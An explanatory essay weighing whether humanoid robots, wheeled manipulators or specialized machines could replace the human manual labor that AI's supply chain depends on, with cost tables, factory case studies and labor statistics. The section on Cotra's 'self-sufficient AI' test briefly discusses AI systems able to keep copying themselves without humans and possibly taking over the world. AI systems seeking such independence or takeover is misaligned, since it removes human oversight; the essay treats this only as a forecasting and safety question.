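# Whether general-purpose humanoid robots would free advanced AI from its dependence on human physical labor

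## The physical work AI depends on and the machines that might take it over

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on physical equipment, and people do most of the manual work behind it. They mine the raw materials, make the chips, build the data centers, string the power lines and replace whatever breaks. AI has taken over a good deal of desk work. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. More than 100 companies now make humanlike robots, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. Cheap, capable versions of these robots might free AI from its need for human hands. Other machines might do that as well or better, or people might stay necessary for decades.

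Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how software and technicians divide the work of fixing network links in the data centers of their employer, Microsoft. Optical cables join the computers, and each cable plugs into a transceiver, a small module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Dirt on the end of a fiber can make the link "flap", or repeatedly lose data and recover. Software detects the fault and writes a ticket saying what is wrong and where. A technician then pulls the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the fiber ends, which on newer cables can mean inspecting eight or more fibers one by one. If that fails too, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network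 card or switch. Most repairs take days, and urgent ones take hours.

Diagnosis used to be manual as well. Data center staff at Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, once had to troubleshoot broken machines on their own, but the company has since automated much of that work. Facebook (2020) used machine learning to predict which repairs a server would need, but still opened a ticket for a person when its automated system could not fix a hardware failure. Microsoft researchers have built prototype robots to help with repairs. One reseats transceivers, and another cleans them and can inspect eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained human. The cleaning robot calls for human help when it cannot confirm that a part is clean. The team has not yet tried to automate laying new fiber. In 2024, Hong and colleagues thought a data center that did all its own repairs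 was many years away.

The physical-labor bottleneck is the limit on what AI can do in the world because it needs people for manual work. An AI that designs a better power plant still needs people to pour the concrete. Binder calls labor the critical brake on physical production because factories can make more machines and tools but not more workers. The bottleneck affects the whole AI supply chain, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from quartz mines and chip factories to power plants and the robots that serve them. It is unclear how many people work along this chain. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, is a debate between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and wished that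 someone would map the chain properly.

### Kinds of robot

Four kinds of machine come up in nearly every argument about what could take over this work. The last column of the table relies on the term "general-purpose robot", which means a robot that can do many different tasks without new hardware or lengthy engineering for each.

| Kind | What it is | Human-shaped? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
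| Humanoid | A robot with a torso, two arms and legs, of roughly human proportions | Yes | That is the aim; in practice, as far as its control software allows |
| Mobile manipulator | One or more robot arms on a moving base, usually wheeled | No | It can be |
| Industrial arm | A jointed arm that stays in one place, typically on a factory floor | No | Rarely, as factories use it now |
| Specialized machine | A machine that someone designed or installed for one task or a narrow family of tasks | Seldom | No, by definition |

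A mobile manipulator with two arms on a wheeled base may be able to stack shelves, load a machine tool and swap a transceiver, but it is not a humanoid because it has no legs. How much that limits it depends on the workplace. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes a humanoid as, functionally, a couple of manipulators on a movable system, whose legs and torso mostly carry the arms to the workstation. If that is right, legs are worth adding only where wheels do badly, on stairs, ladders and broken ground.

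The meaning of "humanoid" is also likely to broaden. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but he expects them to look like neither today's models nor human beings. The claim that AI needs humanoids could turn out false if a humanoid must have legs and human proportions, but it is close to true by definition if any machine with arms and a camera counts.

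Industrial arms already weld, drill, fasten and move heavy parts, but they mostly cannot cope with variation. The arm repeats a fixed motion, so a factory has to present every part in the same place and at the same angle. According to Policy Gradients, most of the cost of installing such a robot is in the setup rather than the robot itself. Specialized machines vary widely in size. Microsoft's fiber cleaner is small, while Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that giant machines from Built Robotics are helping to build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data center. Amazon's warehouse robots, the main example in Fortune's *Specialized robots, not humanoid robots, will dominate robotics*, move inventory and sort packages.

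These categories overlap, because "specialized" describes a machine's use and the other names describe its body. The same arm can be specialized or general-purpose, depending on what controls it. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes a company called Medra, which uses the kind of robots found on Toyota's production lines to operate ordinary laboratory instruments. A normal centrifuge costs $2,000 and an automated one $80,000, so a general-purpose arm that can operate the cheaper one is appealing. Control is also becoming less tied to particular bodies. Phillip Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, starting to operate robots directly, much as they already operate calculators and computers. Researchers had thought such models were too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to do this, but Isola sees those limits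 beginning to ease.

### Three questions

Disputes about humanoids tend to run three questions together:

1. Would full physical automation end AI's dependence on people?
2. Does full physical automation need general-purpose machines?
3. Must those machines be human-shaped?

Full physical automation might not by itself end AI's dependence on people, because a robot physically able to do any manual job would still need to know how to do it. In a debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how was never written down. Even perfectly dexterous robots would face the same problem. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on the profitable parts of that know-how, and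 that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by experiment.

Whether the machines must be general-purpose depends on how many odd jobs there are and how far apart they are. Cotra thinks mining, power construction, maintenance and the surprises that come with them are too varied for dedicated machines. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prefer many small robots with shared parts for their own data centers. They found these cheaper per robot than a single large one such as a humanoid, easier to repair, and better suited to working at height. That is decent evidence about data centers, where one company owns the racks and can rearrange them to suit its robots. It is weaker evidence about jobs like Lee's examples of a technician climbing a telephone pole or moving through a crawl space to connect a fiber.

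Needing general-purpose machines is different from needing human-shaped ones, but the two are easily confused. Early in the debate, Lee said that replacing humans would take humanoid robots. Much later, the interviewer, Clara Collier, asked how machines could take over the whole supply chain, and Cotra answered "general-purpose robotics". Cotra found that plausible because humanoids are, more likely than not, held back by their control rather than their bodies. A good two-armed robot on wheels would provide the generality Cotra is asking for, but it would not be the humanoid Lee is waiting to see.

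### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026) proposes a test for whether AI's dependence on human physical labor has ended. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure (chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain that industry) such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

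Even to stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. Rewriting their own code to run more efficiently would let them add copies for a time, but after that they would need new chips, buildings to house them and power sources. Because the definition includes the word "indefinitely", they would also have to find substitutes whenever a raw material or energy source ran out. The definition doesn't require a particular kind of body, however, and Cotra allows that the whole stack might one day consist of microscopic machines resembling bacteria.

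The test requires deployment as well as capability. If AI could run and repair a power plant through robots but utilities still employed people, and those people died, the AIs might struggle to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid they ran on. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on deployment, and doubts that deployment within the AI industry would lag behind capability by more than a couple of years. Lee expects the physical rollout to be far slower. This disagreement is much of the reason Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Cotra also grants that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, so a lack of self-sufficiency does not guarantee safety.

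### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI's reliance on people can shrink gradually, but AI is self-sufficient only when that reliance reaches zero. In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones for any sector of the economy, based on how much the sector's output would fall if its human workers vanished.

Without human labor, farm output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle in the fields, and everyone would starve. Taking away the machines but keeping the people would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines make each other more productive.

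Machines reach adequacy when they can first produce something without human help. Robots that harvested a few sacks of wheat on their own would qualify, even if they farmed badly. Machines reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would, though people may still be better at many important tasks. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output, because accommodating people reduces output by more than their work adds. Machines have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner hinders the program.

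Parity is less clearly defined than the other two because it depends on which machines are removed. If tractors are removed along with the AIs, people with hand tools would bring in less than a tenth of today's harvest, so robots that could bring in an eighth of it on their own would already be past parity. Cotra's wording removes only the AIs, so people could still use the tractors, and parity would be much further off.

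Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Cotra thought research looked very close to adequacy, with production some way behind. Adequacy in production falls a little short of self-sufficiency. A production chain that makes a few chips by itself is adequate, but if old chips wear out faster than new ones arrive, the AI population still shrinks to zero. Planned Obsolescence places supremacy well beyond self-sufficiency.

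### Growth as a separate target

Economic growth is a different goal from self-sufficiency. A growth forecast estimates how fast output can rise with the help of any people still available, while self-sufficiency depends on what would happen without them. Suppose machines did everything except repair cables on telephone poles. Output could grow enormously, as Binder argues, because workers freed from other jobs could repair the cables, but AIs that needed those cables would fail Cotra's test. Conversely, an AI population that maintained itself and doubled every fifty years would be self-sufficient but would barely affect growth figures. Binder measures physical output rather than gross domestic product, and excludes the work of doctors, lawyers and babysitters.

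There are three main views about who or what will do the physical work. One is that humanoid robots will do it, because stairs, tools and workstations already fit the human body, so a machine with that shape could do almost any job. Another, which Binder and Policy Gradients share, is that many kinds of machine will do it, including factory arms, self-driving excavators and manipulators on mobile bases, in workplaces that no longer need to suit people. Lee holds that specialized machines will take over 95% to 99% of a typical job while people keep doing the rest for a long time. His view is closer to the first than it might appear, because he calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances quickly and hardly anyone builds humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people are still essential.

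## The case that human-shaped robots are the missing worker

Lee's case for humanoids starts from the work that other robots leave to people. In his 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee pointed out that using a humanoid makes no sense for most tasks today. A simpler robot that is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair already does 90% of the task, and it never needs to walk if someone sets a box of parts beside it. Even when better robots reach the 95% to 99% that Lee expects, a person will still have to carry parts to the arm, unload the self-driving truck and fix whatever breaks.

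Improving the specialized machines does not get rid of that person. A faster welding machine needs its parts sooner, and a company that doubles its output will need more people to load the machines. The leftover jobs are also scattered. If the world needs something from a mine in Chile, Lee said, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% the machines can't. These jobs have little in common except that a human body can do all of them. So unless someone redesigns the workplace to eliminate these jobs, replacing the person takes a drop-in worker, meaning a machine that can stand in the same spot and do the same mix of tasks.

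BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, illustrates the gap. According to BMW Group, more than 2,000 robots work in the newest body shop and machines do 99% of the welding, yet 1,000 people work there. Some of them check welds and measure car bodies. Others have lifted sheet-metal parts out of racks and set them on a fixture, where robot arms weld them together. In 2025 the robot maker Figure gave that loading job to its humanoid, Figure 02. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over 11 months the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, three to a car.

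The job required a full cycle every 84 seconds, with each part placed within 5 millimeters of its mark. The reported totals work out to about one cycle every 150 seconds, so either the robot was slower than the line needed or it spent a lot of its running time waiting. Figure also set targets of over 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but published no results for either. The deployment is decent evidence that a humanoid can move parts from a rack to a welding robot, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without a person standing by.

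BMW's next trial follows the same pattern. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes Figure 03 picking unsorted parts out of containers and arranging them on a trolley for an automated vehicle to take to the assembly line. Torka calls humanoids a complement to existing automation, which is the role people have in Lee's account. At a factory owned by the German company Schaeffler, humanoids from Agility Robotics fetch and carry bins, and *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* puts their cost at roughly that of human labor.

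Some of the gaps are very small. A Waymo robotaxi can drive across a city, but it can't leave the curb if the last passenger left a door ajar. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo pays gig workers up to $24 to shut it. A humanoid could do that job, but so could a motor in the door, and Euronews (2026) reports that future Waymo vehicles should have automated doors. When the same gap turns up thousands of times, somebody will eventually build a machine for it, so the drop-in argument is strongest for gaps that are rare or different every time.

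### Why Lee counts humanoids

Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is about fifty years away, but he thinks humanoid robots are what would prove him wrong. Better factory arms and more self-driving trucks would be consistent with full automation, but also with people continuing to do the last few percent of the work. A boom in humanoids would be harder to reconcile with people keeping that work, because the main reason to pay for a whole artificial body is to put it where a person used to be. If humanoids fill a larger and larger share of jobs, Lee thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so.

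Lee thinks that cheap, reliable humanoids with crude hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fit existing machines with bigger knobs. He cares at least as much about cost and repairs. A robot wouldn't replace a worker if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

The number of humanoids could mislead as an indicator, though, in either direction. Companies might buy them for research or publicity without replacing any workers. Or they might replace people completely with two-armed robots on wheels, which Lee's count might or might not include, depending on what the manufacturer called them. Cotra would rather count the people the AI supply chain still needs. She expects specialized robots to cause much of the decline in that number, but grants that Lee might be right about the last mile, which could take humanoids "or something more exotic."

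### Cotra's analogy with mental work

Cotra has a different reason to expect general-purpose robots, based on how computers took over mental work. Computers could do arithmetic early because people could write down the procedure. Programs built for the purpose then handled chess and certain kinds of search, but the remaining work was too varied for that approach. Systems trained on a very broad mix of material later learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions, all at around the same time.

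Cotra thinks physical work is following the same path as desk work. Machines took over some tasks in the 1700s and 1800s and others in the 1950s. Self-driving cars go a step further because they handle a huge range of situations, but they can only drive. She expects broadly trained robots to take over the varied work that remains, much as language models did with the rest of desk work.

The analogy is a good argument for general-purpose robots but a weak one for giving them legs. In mental work, it was the software that became general, and broadly trained software could presumably run a pair of arms on wheels as well as a humanoid. General software also didn't make older machines useless. A language model doing accounts gets better results by calling a calculator than by doing long division itself. Likewise, there would be good reason to have a general-purpose robot load the welding machine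 and leave the welding to the machine, as in the Spartanburg body shop.

The two cases also differ in cost. Once a company has trained a language model, it can use the same model for an obscure task at almost no extra cost, but every additional robot needs its own motors, joints and battery. A general-purpose robot therefore has to justify its cost on each task.

### A break-even example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a specialized machine costs F to engineer and install, runs for N hours over its life, and costs c per hour to run. Each hour of its work then costs

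F/N + c

Let F be $500,000 and c be $3. A general-purpose robot, which needs no special engineering, costs a flat $8 an hour.

| Hours of use (N) | Engineering cost per hour | Total cost per hour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $417 | $420 | General robot |
| 20,000 | $25 | $28 | General robot |
| 100,000 | $5 | $8 | Equal |
| 200,000 | $2.50 | $5.50 | Specialized machine |

The general robot does better than the specialized machine on rare tasks but worse on common ones. The top row is about equal to a chore that takes 20 minutes a day for ten years, as a lot of carrying, unloading and fixing does. No one would spend half a million dollars automating one such chore, but a robot that can do thirty of them in turn could be worth buying. One machine would need more than twenty years of non-stop work to reach 200,000 hours, so in practice that figure means many copies of one design.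 The formula understates the specialized machine's cost there, because each copy has to be installed separately.

The $8 is close to what a humanoid might cost an hour now. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000, or $3.80 an hour over three years of round-the-clock work. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price roughly doubles that, and electricity adds about three cents, for a total of around $7.65. Running the AI could add as much as $10 an hour at first, though Todd expects this cost to become negligible within six years. Three years of continuous work is also an optimistic assumption. On the BMW line, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part.

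If the general robot also takes twice as long as a specialized machine on each job, it costs $16 to do what that machine does in an hour, and the break-even point drops from 100,000 hours to about 38,000.

Better AI would have opposing effects on the break-even point. Todd thinks a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run. At that price it would be cheaper than the specialized machine in this example for every task, however common, because the specialized machine costs $3 an hour even before engineering costs. But cheap motors and good software would help specialized machines too. Policy Gradients predicts that AI will cut the cost of setting up industrial robots. If F fell to $100,000, the specialized machine would break even after only 20,000 hours.

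The formula doesn't depend on the general robot's shape. If a wheeled robot with two arms cost $7 an hour and a humanoid $8, employers would choose the wheeled one for every job that both could do. The case for a human shape therefore has to rest on jobs that the wheeled robot can't do or can't learn as easily.

### Workplaces built for people

Factories have conveyor belts at hand height and stairs between floors because people work there. Policy Gradients argues that a humanoid could therefore replace a worker one-for-one without much rebuilding. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast robots could build more robots, says many early robots may be humanoid because most equipment is designed for human workers. Both expect other shapes to do better once people redesign the equipment, so they see the humanoid's advantage as mostly that it could be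 put to work sooner.

Fitting into workplaces built for people is a real advantage, because redesigning everything takes years. But a robot with arms at human height and cameras at head height gets most of that advantage without legs. BMW is trying out such a robot, Hexagon Robotics' AEON, at its plant in Leipzig. AEON has a humanlike upper body that can take different hands, grippers and scanning tools, and it moves on wheels. BMW planned to start a pilot in summer 2026, with AEON working on high-voltage batteries and component manufacturing. Figure 02, which worked at Spartanburg, had legs, and its makers had to work on placing its feet quickly and accurately. It took about 40 steps per car, and Figure's description of the job mentions no stairs or ladders.

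US government surveys of the physical demands of work give a rough idea of how many jobs need legs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Production occupations* covers factory workers and related trades in 2025, and its *Civilian workers* covers the whole workforce in 2024. The other two rows are the bureau's 2024 figures for repair work and for construction and extraction, which includes mining.

| Workers | Must climb stairs or ramps | Must work in low postures |
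|---|---|---|
| All civilian workers | 19.6% | 56.1% |
| Production | 20.3% | 67.5% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 53.1% | 90.7% |

About four in five production workers never have to climb stairs or ramps at work, which weakens the case for legged robots in factories. The share of production jobs that require legs is probably even smaller than the remaining fifth, because wheeled robots can handle ramps. The case for humanoids is stronger outside factories, since more than half of construction and extraction workers have to climb stairs or ramps, as do over a third of installation and repair workers.

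The right-hand column may matter more. Low postures are stooping, crouching, kneeling or crawling, and nearly every repair worker has to do some of this. A wheeled robot whose torso bends or slides down could reach a low shelf. Getting under a pipe or along a crawl space would be harder, though a small tracked robot might do that better than a humanoid. Climbing ladders is harder still. Data centers need pipes and cooling, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2017 show that 88% of plumbing jobs and 84% of heating and air-conditioning jobs involved climbing ladders, ropes or scaffolds, compared with fewer than one in five jobs overall.

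These are shares of workers rather than of working hours, so someone who climbs one flight of stairs a day may count the same as a roofer. They probably overstate how much legs matter for economic growth, because a company could give wheeled robots the ground-floor work and have people climb the ladders, an option self-sufficient AI would not have.

### Learning from human movement

The remaining argument for human shape is about training data. The internet supplied language models with text, but nobody has a comparable record of robots doing chores. Researchers therefore record people doing chores, using body sensors or head-mounted cameras, or have people steer robots by remote control. Policy Gradients argues that the resulting data are easier to transfer to a humanoid because the movements are already human-shaped. If so, humanoids could learn odd jobs sooner than other robots, and those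 are the jobs Lee thinks people will keep.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this. They trained a robot-control model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of each person's wrist and fingers, and the team converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways. The model learned to predict what the wrists and hands would do next. Its prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled, and the real robot performed better when the error was lower. On five tasks, including sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, the final version raised the average success rate by 54% over a model trained without the human video.

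The robot in those tests was a Galaxea R1Pro, which has two arms and a wheeled base. Zheng and colleagues call it a humanoid, though it has no legs. They kept the base and torso still throughout. The model had learned from wrist and finger movements, so it did not need legs for tasks at a table.

The robot's hands don't have to match human hands closely either. Zheng and colleagues also tested a Unitree G1, a legged humanoid with three-fingered hands, and human video raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks. *Ego2X* (2026) turns head-camera video into training data for two-jawed grippers as well as dexterous hands. It works out where the person touched the object, then finds a grip that suits the robot. With *HumanEgo* (2026), robots learned tasks such as restacking cups and turning a crank from about 30 minutes of human video each.

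Training on human video still requires robot data. Zheng and colleagues needed four hours of matched robot recordings for the middle stage of training, then 100 remote-controlled demonstrations for each of four tasks and 20 for the fifth. But robot data may make the robot's shape matter less. *ActiveScale* (2026) cites work in which robots became able to learn from human recordings once their own training data were varied enough. It also notes that head-camera footage shows how people move their heads to find things and see around obstacles. Copying those movements requires a movable camera, which a wheeled robot can have.

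None of these experiments compares a legged robot with a wheeled one on a job that uses the whole body, where human shape should help most. Someone hauling a cable up a stairwell braces, leans and shifts their feet, and a recording of their wrists leaves most of that out. *EgoLive* (2026) lists a project, EgoHumanoid, that uses human recordings to teach robots to walk and handle objects at the same time. If the approach works, human recordings will give humanoids a head start on largely the same jobs that wheeled robots can't reach.

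## The case that many kinds of machine would do the work

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that if software can learn to run a humanoid, it can probably learn to run an excavator too. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. People already build underwater structures and perform surgery by remote control, so an AI that could do every remote job should also be able to operate machines. It would then make sense to build many kinds of machine for it, including humanoids. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's research note, doubt that any single robot will be able to copy itself. They picture a set of factories whose machines make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group.

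Binder examines the work in more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*. Binder starts with an economy that keeps today's US production methods, replaces its workers with robots and computer chips, and makes only what it needs to grow. Most of its jobs are in heavy industry. Binder split those jobs into tasks using O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and weighted the tasks by the number of people who do them.

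| Type of task | Share of labor | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a desk | About 53% | Nothing, or software |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone or four-legged robot that carries them |
| Moving around and handling things | 33% | Robots with arms, grippers or tools |

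The second row already has examples. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell haul trucks that drive themselves around mines, and automated cranes stack containers with nobody in the cab. Such systems work only under limited conditions. Waymo, for example, still has to map each new city before its cars can drive there. Binder expects an AI with human-level intelligence to need much less preparation.

Factory jobs make up half of the manual work in the last row, outdoor jobs 32%, and maintenance and repair 18%. Legs looked most useful in construction and repair, so the case for humanoids is strongest for at most about a sixth of all the labor in Binder's economy. The split is approximate because it sorts whole occupations, and factory workers also fix machines.

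### Work designed for hands

Factory work seems to need hands partly because people designed it for workers who have them. A human welder needs fingers and a flexible wrist to hold a torch, but a robot arm can have the torch bolted to its end. Binder compares this with AI agents that write programs without typing at a keyboard.

Specialized machines already do a good deal of skilled handwork. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from changes in the turning force. Ultrasonic welders splice wires, and a robot can apply a bead of sealant instead of the gasket a person would peel and stick. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a person typically still feeds these machines and positions the work. This is the leftover job Lee worries about, but it takes much less dexterity than the original one, and Binder thinks simple grippers can do it. Robot hands are still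 far clumsier than human hands, but this matters less if engineers can remove most of the need for hands.

Engineers can also change the product so that building it takes less dexterity. Parts that slide onto locating pins line up without anyone feeling for the right position. If a building has cable runs that a machine can reach, nobody has to thread wire through a pipe. Suppliers already ship whole power rooms assembled and tested in a factory, which need only a few connections on site instead of weeks of cramped wiring.

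*Toward deep automation* takes the idea furthest. Suppose a product takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A manufacturer could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or line up 1,000 simple devices that each perform a single motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line costs a hundredth as much and makes ten times as many products, so each dollar buys 1,000 times the output. On this view, AI would contribute mainly by designing such lines, which today takes a lot of expensive engineering.

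The calculation leaves out breakdowns. If each device jammed once in 10,000 motions, almost one product in ten would hit a jam somewhere on the line (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%). Somebody or something would have to clear these jams, which is varied work that single-motion devices can't do.

*Toward deep automation* grants that assembling one-off machinery for these lines needs something like human adaptability, but considers this unimportant because such assembly is rare. That is reasonable for estimating how much the factory can produce, but not for judging whether AI could be self-sufficient, because a job that comes up once a year can still stop a factory for good if nothing can do it.

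### Work that rules out a human shape

Some jobs are impossible for anything built like a person. Policy Gradients' July 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation lists lifting 2,000 kilograms, working in great heat, and moving semiconductor wafers (the thin discs on which factories make chips) without damaging or contaminating them. Industrial arms already do such work. Some lift 2,300 kilograms, and manufacturers sell sealed versions for foundries.

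These examples show that humanoids can't be the whole robot workforce, but hardly anyone says they would be. The dispute is over the jobs of the people who load and repair such machines. Policy Gradients makes a more telling point, that companies keep showing humanoids shoveling snow, vacuuming floors and driving cars, even though simpler machines such as autonomous snowblowers, robot vacuums and self-driving cars do these jobs better.

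### Why an arm costs more to install than to buy

The biggest drawback of specialized machines is the cost of setting them up. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed European robot makers and manufacturers. Specialist companies called integrators design a work cell around the robot arm, often with a safety cage. They connect the arm to the sensors and controllers on the line and program it for its task. Even a small change to the line can mean calling the integrator back. One large integrator told the researchers that integration is still expensive even though robots are now inexpensive.

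In *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today*, Buchner, Kleinhans and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by their employer, Boston Consulting Group, that roughly 75% of the total cost of owning a traditional robot goes on setting it up and re-engineering it for new products. Emergence Capital's *Robotics’ Missing Piece* similarly describes a $25,000 arm turning into a six-figure project after months of custom work.

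AI could cut this cost, because an arm that recognizes a part in any position doesn't need a custom fixture to hold it. Buchner and colleagues report that the electronics maker Foxconn has shown robots picking components out of unsorted bins. An AI controlling the arm could also handle the rare cases that engineers now have to prevent in advance. Binder argues that a process that runs correctly 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI notices and fixes the failures in the other 0.1%.

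It is less clear how far the cost will fall. Buchner and colleagues think software can cut setup and re-engineering by up to half. Emergence Capital says robots that use models from Physical Intelligence take days rather than months to set up, but it is an investor in that company.

The earlier break-even example shows how much the answer matters. In that example, a specialized machine cost F to engineer and install and $3 an hour to run, while a general-purpose robot cost a flat $8 an hour.

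| Cost to engineer and install (F) | Cost per hour over 20,000 hours | Hours of use needed to match the general robot |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $28.00 | 100,000 |
| $250,000 | $15.50 | 50,000 |
| $50,000 | $5.50 | 10,000 |

At the original price, the specialized machine was much too expensive for a 20,000-hour job. It would still be too expensive if F were halved, as Buchner and colleagues think possible for the setup portion. If F fell to a tenth, the machine would be affordable for that job, and would pay off in about 14 months if it ran around the clock. Better AI could therefore help specialized machines as well as humanoids. But the tenfold cut is an assumption, and hardware prices limit how far F can fall. If the arm costs $25,000, only $25,000 is left for tooling, installation and everything else.

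Some buyers expected cobots, which are lighter arms that can work next to people, to make integrators unnecessary. In The Robot Report, Stieler (2026) calls that promise a myth, because even simple robots need extra equipment, risk assessments and someone who knows the process. Unlike cobots, an AGI might supply the process knowledge. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) adds that the field lacks common standards for fitting advanced robot software into industrial systems. Humanoids would face some of the same problems, since a factory would also have to check that they are safe and teach them the job.

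One drawback of having many kinds of robot, according to Buchner and colleagues, is that each new body needs more training data, because dexterous skills still don't transfer easily between robots with different joints, sensors or grippers. A company that made a million copies of one humanoid could pool what all of them learned. The human-video experiments suggest that this advantage is shrinking, at least for hands and grippers. The hardware need not differ much either. Policy Gradients points out that humanoid and industrial arms use the same kinds of components, including reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint.

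### The lesson of the electric motor

Policy Gradients compares humanoids to the first electric motors in factories. In steam-powered factories, a central engine drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, they kept the old layout and gained little. The large gains came after each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor around the flow of work. A humanoid at a human workstation would likewise be useful, but it would fall well short of what a redesigned factory could achieve.

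Historians largely support this. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, that put its motors in the basement near the engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that the large productivity gains came late. US manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By then, individual motors had made it possible to build lighter, single-story plants in which materials moved in a line.

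Many factories made the change gradually, through an intermediate stage called group drive, in which one motor ran a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Devine found that this already let owners put related machines together and shut down one department without stopping the others. In 1897 a company in Middletown, Connecticut, built a factory with six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward with long shafts. By analogy, a factory could gain a good deal by rebuilding one department for robots and leaving the rest alone.

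David and Wright credit the 1920s boom to cheaper electricity from large utilities and a change in the labor market, as well as to motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to other prices. Employers became more selective about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

The analogy probably understates how much humanoids would save. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but Devine puts fuel for electricity at only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so a better power source could not save much by itself. Wages are usually a much larger expense. A humanoid that did a job for a fraction of the wage would save a substantial amount immediately, even in a badly laid-out factory.

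The history also gives a reason to expect redesign to be slow. David and Wright attribute much of the delay before the 1920s to old plants that still worked and so were unprofitable to replace. Some factories still ran on electrically driven line shafts in the 1960s. Old plants would slow redesign less in the economy Binder forecasts, in which output doubles every year or so once machines do all the work, because most factories would soon be new. But they would still slow it in the first few years, when nearly every factory would be old.

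Part of the gain from redesigning a factory also comes only when robots do nearly all the manual work. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) notes that a factory with 70% of its tasks automated still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable air and shift schedules for the people who do the rest. It estimates that a plant can drop all this only when robots do between 90% and 98% of the manual tasks, depending on the industry. US safety guidelines also call for guardrails around industrial robots and lower speeds near people, and a factory can't ignore them while anyone is still inside.

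A few factories are close to that point. People call them "lights-out" because machines can work in the dark. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, uses robots to assemble robots with minimal supervision, and Xiaomi runs phone plants in a similar way. These factories are good evidence that routine production can go on with very few people and no humanoids, but much weaker evidence that it can go on with no people at all. According to Policy Gradients, the robots repeat the same motions with little variation, and people would have to reprogram them if the process changed.

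### Where machines still struggle

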